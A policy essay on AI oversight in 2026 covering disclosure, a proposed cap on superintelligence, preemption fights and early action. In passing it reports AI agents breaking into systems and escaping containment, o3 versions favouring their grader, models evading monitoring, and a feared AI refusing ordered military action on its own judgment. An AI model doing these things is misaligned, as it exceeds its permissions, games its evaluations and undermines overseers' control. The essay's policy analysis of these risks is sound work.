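**Trade secrets.** There is good evidence that disclosure can hurt a company. Anthropic had METR remove informative evidence from a public assessment, and xAI went to court over its training data. But companies also share secrets when they want to. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published internal measurements of its models, although he acknowledged that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). If a company can publish such figures, it is hard to see why it could not give similar ones to a few officials in confidence.

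Companies also complain that state laws conflict. State legislators introduced well over a thousand AI bills in 2026, and a company may reasonably worry about complying with dozens of them. But the conflict is still small for frontier safety, because New York copied most of California's definitions. The complaint would be more convincing if the companies supported an equally strict federal law. Citation Needed describes Leading the Future as pushing a federal framework that would override stronger state rules, including those on liability.

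**Distrust of government competence.** Companies have reason to doubt the government's competence, given CAISI's small staff and the Commerce Department's handling of Fable. But this is an argument for building a better regulator. OpenAI's request for a stronger CAISI fits the stated concern better than campaigning against legislators who want oversight does.

**Fear of political control.** A government that can stop a dangerous model can also use that power against a company it dislikes. The dispute over Fable made this fear more credible, but Anthropic responded by asking for a proper legal process. Without one, officials can improvise, as they did with Fable and GPT-5.6. Companies that fear political control therefore have reason to want a carefully written statute, even if they oppose giving a minister broad discretion.

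**Legal exposure.** If a developer writes down that an agent might break into other companies' systems and releases the agent anyway, a victim's lawyer can use that document to argue that the developer was careless. Companies rarely give this as a reason, so the evidence is indirect. *WIRED* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill to shield developers from liability for some catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, connects the wider technology industry's lobbying to court defeats in Los Angeles and New Mexico. Those cases concerned social media, but they showed that a technology company's internal documents can count against it with a jury.

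Lawmakers could address this last fear. American law already keeps air-crash investigators' official reports out of civil trials for damages, so that people can help establish what went wrong. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using a developer's incident report in court. Developers would have one less reason to keep quiet, and plaintiffs could still prove the same facts from other evidence.

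### The proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree to limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. OpenAI's essay argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender that control.

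Such a limit needs a measure. Pachocki had suggested basing it partly on perplexity, which, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains, gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln *p*, and perplexity = *e*^loss.

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. The measure appeals to officials because it produces one number, does not depend on a choice of exam questions, and reflects better training methods as well as more computing power.

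Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) describes them.

The first problem with limiting models by their loss is that developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect anything a model learns afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's scale of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

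Second, developers could game the measure. Kaplan thinks a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost. An outside auditor would not necessarily solve this, because an accurate measurement of such a model would still give the misleading number.

Third, a cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The experiment in which later versions of o3 increasingly favoured their grader also supports Kaplan's view.

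In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much progress a cap would not prevent. Among reasoning models with public weights, ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as ability at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a strict cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress by less than that, because companies would move money and staff into kinds of training it did not restrict. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

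Kaplan gives convincing reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had also proposed other measurements. Kaplan's own list adds a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The evasion measure would be the most useful to an official worried about misbehaviour, because a model that can misbehave undetected is dangerous even if its general ability is modest.

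### Shared interest or a bid to write the rules

The exchange is some evidence of a shared interest, because OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures that could help their competitors, which is riskier than signing a statement. Companies in a race would probably also want a common limit, for the same reasons that each is unwilling to slow down alone.

The proposal also gives both companies influence over the rules. A cap on loss would most restrict a developer that relied on pre-training, while a cap on overall ability would most restrict whoever had the best finished model. Each company knows far more than any official about which measure would suit it. The proposal leaves out enforcement. In Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, companies would individually adopt common limits and commit not to cross them early. These commitments would be voluntary, and developers have changed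 such commitments before when rivals got ahead.

The essay's timing raises suspicion because it appeared less than four weeks after elections that went badly for Leading the Future. But OpenAI had asked for shared standards in September, before the elections, and the summer's break-ins gave it another reason to do so. OpenAI most likely wants a limit and also wants to help choose it. Officials do not need to work out how much each motive matters, because OpenAI's motives would matter much less if it supported a bill that let the government verify the measurements and penalise a company for crossing the limit.

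### Whether incumbents gain from regulation

A more suspicious view is that large developers want regulation because it would crush smaller ones. Complying with a rule often costs about the same whatever a company's size. If audits and paperwork cost $5m a year, a developer with $10bn in revenue spends 0.05% of it on them, while a start-up with $20m spends 25%. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Citation Needed also notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would benefit its business.

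If this were the main motive, the biggest companies should be pressing for strict rules that cover everyone, but they have mostly lobbied against such rules. Google and Meta wanted to stop states from regulating, and OpenAI's president joined start-up investors in financing a campaign for lighter rules. Those investors would naturally oppose a plan to burden small companies, so it is odd that a leader of the largest incumbent joined them.

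The companies that asked for rules often asked that small developers be exempt. In 2023, The Decoder reported that Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever had argued that models below a high capability threshold should be exempt from such regulation. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, places its heavier duties on large developers, including Anthropic.

The evidence better supports the narrower suspicion that large companies gain from helping to write whatever regulation comes, even if they do not want more of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the government's testing framework while other developers could not read it. A liability shield for companies that publish safety reports would most benefit those with the most to lose in court. Exempting start-ups does not help a developer that has just outgrown the exemption and must compete with companies many times its size.

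The proposed limit on superintelligence is harder to classify. A fixed limit would hurt the leading company most, because it would have to stop there while its rivals caught up. But if companies could exceed the limit by proving that their safeguards worked, the advantage would go to those that could afford the best proof or had helped decide what counted as proof. Lawmakers could reduce that advantage by having public testers set the standard of proof and by paying for smaller developers' tests.

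## Why governments have not built stronger oversight

Governments can impose oversight that companies oppose, but few have built the means to check a developer's claims. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) compares the public arrangements of 24 countries as of 31 August 2026. Most were fairly well prepared in setting up institutions, but weaker at evaluating models, verifying compliance and holding anyone accountable. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. This pattern is plausible because announcing an office costs much less than staffing a laboratory, though some governments may have abilities they do not publicise.

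Governments have not built stronger oversight partly because some politicians think it would do more harm than good, and some fear losing ground to another country. Governments also split responsibility for AI among many offices, and any law is hard to pass and fund.

### The case against oversight

In September 2026 President Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "hoax". The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress should "not smother American innovation". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports both remarks.

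Democrats generally want stricter AI rules than Republicans, but Touchberry found lawmakers "all over the map" within each party (*Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, 2026). At a House roundtable in April, Republican Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction", while fellow Republican Eric Burlison asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms (Rep. Dave Min's office, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026).

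Opponents of stronger oversight have better arguments than the president's. One is that legislators may write rules before they understand the technology. Senator Martin Heinrich, who was working on AI legislation in 2023, said people wanted to move fast but "there's risk in that too" (*Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence*, The Spokesman-Review). The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. California's SB 53 was less than a year old when the Hugging Face break-in occurred, and its definitions did not cover it.

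These failures came from trying to predict which systems and harms would matter. A duty to keep logs and to report any agent that enters a computer without permission requires much less prediction. Legislators can also renew a law periodically or let it expire, and they can let officials revise its details. Waiting would not solve the problem, because AI will probably still be changing faster than legislators can act in 2030. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, planned to tell an audience that "By the time we act, AI will have evolved into something new", according to Good Morning America (2023).

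Another argument is that oversight deprives people of useful products by delaying them or keeping them off the market. Congress tightened drug approval in 1962, and the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Other economists attributed less of the decline to the law. Regulators may also be too cautious, because the public blames them for approving a dangerous product, while people who would have benefited from a delayed one rarely find out.

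The size of this cost depends on what the government requires. Suppose a new model would give its users $20m of benefits a day and a review delays it by 30 days. The review would cost users $600m, so to be worthwhile it would have to cut the chance of a $50bn accident by more than 1.2 percentage points. A review might achieve that for a new kind of agent, but probably not for a routine update. The argument is therefore strong against licensing every release, but weak against requiring developers to report incidents such as an escaped agent, because those reports don't delay any product.

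Oversight can also threaten free speech. The US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak, and in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled subjects such as hate speech. xAI made a similar argument in its lawsuit over training data. The danger is greater where a government controls what models may say, as in China, where 2023 rules require the output of public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

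Most oversight of misbehaviour concerns actions, such as deleting records or breaking into a computer, and few people regard laws against hacking as censorship. The line between actions and speech is not always clear, since the false murder tip was only words. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of censorship by asking for facts about what an agent did and by not testing a model's political opinions.

The hardest objection to answer is that a government that judges models' behaviour also decides what counts as good behaviour. At the April roundtable, Representative John McGuire worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because of its own moral conclusions. Representative Yassamin Ansari worried about how the administration was using AI in the war with Iran. Testers might record the same refusal as a fault or a safeguard, depending on whether they shared McGuire's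 view or Ansari's. In July 2025 Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality.

However, the lack of an oversight law has not kept politics out of government decisions about AI. Axios reported that the defence secretary was openly disdainful of Anthropic when the Commerce Department acted against Fable. A clear statute would limit officials' discretion, but a president who controlled the testers could still pressure them, so Congress would also need to make the testers independent.

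### Competition between countries

Countries compete over AI, as companies do. A government that slows its own developers may help those in another country, and no higher authority can impose the same rule on both countries. In his September post, Trump claimed that President Xi had said China would do "absolutely nothing" to stand in AI's way.

China already regulates AI, so an American official cannot assume that the United States would be regulating alone. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register many kinds of chatbot that they offer to the Chinese public. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. These are only plans, and China's cabinet had already listed an AI law among its intended legislation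 in 2023. The existing rules also focus on what chatbots say, so they may do little to stop an AI agent from breaking into a hospital's computers.

Smaller AI powers worry about the United States as well as China. Britain's government promised in July 2024 to introduce a law covering the developers of the most powerful models. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June it reported that they would take at least another year to prepare a broader bill. UK AISI therefore still has no power over the developers whose models it tests.

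After the European Union passed its AI law, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Rules for AI inside products such as medical devices would take effect as late as August 2028. The Commission's main explanation was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, but it also wanted to make European businesses more competitive. The proposal kept the Commission's new powers over developers of general-purpose models, the powers most relevant to the 2026 break-ins.

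The strength of this argument, like that of the companies' argument about Chinese rivals, depends largely on how much a rule would slow development. A 30-day review delays sales of a finished model, but the developer can work on the next one in the meantime, so the country loses some revenue and perhaps a little of its technical lead. A limit on training would reduce that lead much more, and a government could reasonably refuse one unless its rivals accepted the same limit and let others verify their compliance.

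Oversight can also help a country compete. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told the April roundtable that the United States could lose its advantage in AI if Congress did not act on national security concerns. A developer that cannot contain its AI agents in a test environment may also struggle to protect itself against foreign spies.

### Divided authority in Washington

Even officials who agree that the government should act may disagree over who should do it. Anthropic switched off Fable in June because of a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. But Amazon had taken its safety concerns to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. CAISI's director and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were both holding technical meetings in Washington.

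Axios reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together. The government was also losing people who knew the subject. David Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan and Cairncross's head of policy were about to leave. A developer that discovered a dangerous agent that month might not have known which official to contact.

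Some overlap between government offices' responsibilities is useful, because one office may notice what another missed, and a company would find it harder to win over several offices than one. But if no office has a clear duty to act, each can assume that another will.

Trump responded by announcing the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the vice president, the defence and treasury secretaries, Sacks, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The group has 120 days to complete a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's responsibilities, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). The report is therefore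 due around 1 February 2027.

The group is senior enough to settle the rivalries, but it could also become part of them, since it has no legal powers and includes people from both sides of earlier disputes. Trump told it to keep America in the lead as well as protect Americans, and those aims may conflict when a leading company's model fails a test. Officials can judge the group's report by whether it names the office that must receive incident reports and the office that can order a developer to stop.

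In Congress, too, several committees claim jurisdiction over AI. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján asked for a dedicated bipartisan panel to coordinate the work (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator John Hickenlooper also proposed a select committee in a November letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), saying it could complement the existing ones. Such a committee could hold hearings and keep expert staff, but it could not speed up a vote if the older committees kept control of their bills.

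### The American bills of 2026

The biggest dispute in Congress has been over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies want it so they can follow one set of rules. Opponents fear that Congress would replace state laws with something weaker. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then, arguing that no president or agency can erase a state's laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

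The Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a draft on 4 June, offered companies three years without state rules on developing AI models in exchange for federal audits and penalties of up to $1m a day. Under the draft, states could still regulate how people used AI, and state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", although the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

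The draft had three sponsors from each party, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. His group was already running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Republican Representative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported. Industry and labour groups also objected.

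Carson's worry is reasonable because states have acted faster than Congress. Under the draft, a state that noticed a new danger in 2027 could not have written its own rule for developers until the three years were over. The case for the draft is that no state can match a federal auditor's access to secrets, and that a company's model is the same in Ohio as in California. Congress could address much of what both sides want by overriding a state rule only when it duplicates a federal rule that is at least as strict.

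The sponsors moved in this direction on 23 July, seven weeks after releasing the draft, when they introduced the parts about frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower form of preemption. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this fast for Congress on any subject. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, had criticised the first version but called the new one "the strongest ai safety proposal to date", in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The U.S. House of Representatives sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees, where it remained in September.

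That month, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for evaluating AI systems. They cited the summer's break-ins and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender. But Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. The House Science Committee had approved its CAISI bill unanimously in June, but a committee's approval achieves little if the leadership does not schedule a vote.

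Much of the reason is that most bills fail. A bill in Congress needs the support of a committee and a majority in each chamber, usually 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. A bill with a 70% chance of passing each of five such stages would have only a 17% chance of becoming law. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to start again. If a law creates an office, that office must then compete for funding every year.

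The elections improved the prospects for stronger oversight but did not remove these hurdles. Democrats will control both chambers from January. According to Hickenlooper's letter, they could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes and at least eleven to override a veto. Trump's view is hard to predict. About two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, he signed the Accord, which accepts that its terms may become law.

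Hickenlooper told both candidates to lead the Senate's new majority, Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked each for a plan for his first day. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones without human control. Van Hollen replied with a plan that would require independent evaluation of the leading companies and make developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

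A federal standard is therefore more likely than it was in the summer. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the new Congress to leave the patchwork of state laws in place even if it passes a federal standard. Smith also notes that technology shares lost $2.5tn in the days after the election. Opponents of regulation can use the figure to argue that even the prospect of regulation is expensive, though the fall may have had other causes.

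### Why public support has not become law

Voters do not seem to be the obstacle. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in the 2026 midterms called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress.

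But the exit poll combined two subjects. A voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion on whether a developer should report an escaped agent. Hickenlooper's letter mentions jobs, energy bills and water before catastrophic risk. A politician can respond to voters angry about data centres by opposing a local one, which is easier and more visible than passing a law on audits.

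Congress also cannot tell from general support for regulation which rules to pass. Suppose 80% of voters want regulation, half of them through a single federal law and half through the states. Legislators who represent either half can block the other's bill, so no new law passes. The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws resembled this.

Bills advance more easily when the victims are obvious. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that the Senate passed a bill in January to let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make them. By contrast, few voters have knowingly encountered an AI agent that exceeded its instructions. Solender points out that Congress now tends to reach big bipartisan agreements after crises, such as the pandemic. The break-ins of 2026 frightened many legislators but injured nobody, so they may not have been serious enough to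 force a vote.

It also matters that Schumer held much of the Senate's 2023 discussion of AI in private forums with company leaders and other experts. Hickok and Rotenberg consider this a serious mistake. When meetings are private, voters cannot tell who argued against a rule, or punish a senator for dropping it, though privacy can let people speak frankly.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

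Legislators who accept the case for stronger oversight may still prefer to wait until the danger is clearer. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem with waiting in 1980. When a technology is new, governments could easily change how it develops, but they do not know what needs changing. By the time they know, businesses and the public depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive.

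Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that late action on AI could become impossible as well as expensive. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI. He examines whether governments that decided to restrain AI in the future would still be able to. He lists 15 developments that could prevent them and classes five as almost impossible to reverse.

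Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which governments can find because most of them are in a few large data centres. Running the finished model takes only a few chips. A government therefore has a good chance of stopping a dangerous model before it is trained, but a poor one afterwards. Even if the developer deleted the model, it could not prove to a rival country that it had kept no copy.

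Better training methods also make chips a less useful point of control. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, somewhere between 20 months and six years from now, 100 chips could train the same model as fast as 100,000 chips can today, and nobody could reliably find every group of 100 chips.

Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, require companies to report their models' abilities, and begin talks with China. He does not ask them to stop AI development now. He concedes that leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today, but notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

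Barnett argues that governments should act early because they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, but he cannot say when that point will come. His warning is fair, but someone could have given it in 2020 and could give it again in 2035, so it cannot justify a precaution however much harm it does. The usual case for waiting is that some regulatory mistakes are hard to undo. An industry that moves abroad may not come back, and officials rarely give up a power once they have it.

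A government can weigh the two risks by asking what each precaution costs. It should pay for one now if

cost < chance of needing it × chance that waiting would make it unavailable × loss it would prevent.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a government will need to restrain AI in five years, a 20% chance that it will then be unable to if it has not prepared, and a $1tn loss if it needs to and cannot. Preparation is worth up to $20bn, so a chip register costing $2bn would be a bargain. An immediate pause that cost $300bn in lost benefits would not be worthwhile, because it would save only $20bn on average even if it were certain to prevent the loss. Someone who put the possible loss at $20tn would still buy the register, but would also accept the pause, because they would value preventing the loss at up to $400bn.

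Some of Barnett's precautions have bigger drawbacks than he suggests. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing power from large companies, which could hurt universities and start-ups and make the large companies more powerful. He would also require chips that work only if their location can be verified. A government that controlled such a system could use it against a company it disliked.

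The argument is also mainly about stopping dangerous training, and Barnett says his measures matter less for rules based on liability or company reports. A legislature could still pass an incident-reporting law in 2030, although it would have lost four years of evidence, the public would have borne any harm in the meantime, and companies might have more influence by then.

The need for better evidence is not a good reason to delay reporting and testing, because they are how governments get that evidence. A legislator who wants to know how often agents escape before deciding whether to regulate them needs someone to count the escapes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who doubt that AI will soon be catastrophic, oppose drastic restrictions in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* but support policies that gather evidence, including incident reporting.

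Gathering evidence, whether through a series of forums or a 120-day report, can become an excuse for never deciding. Legislators could guard against this by agreeing in advance on what evidence would change their minds. For example, a law could require Congress to vote on stricter rules within 60 days if auditors found that developers were failing to detect more than a tenth of staged escapes. People who expect few problems would have little to fear from such a clause, and it would guarantee a vote if those who expect many were right.
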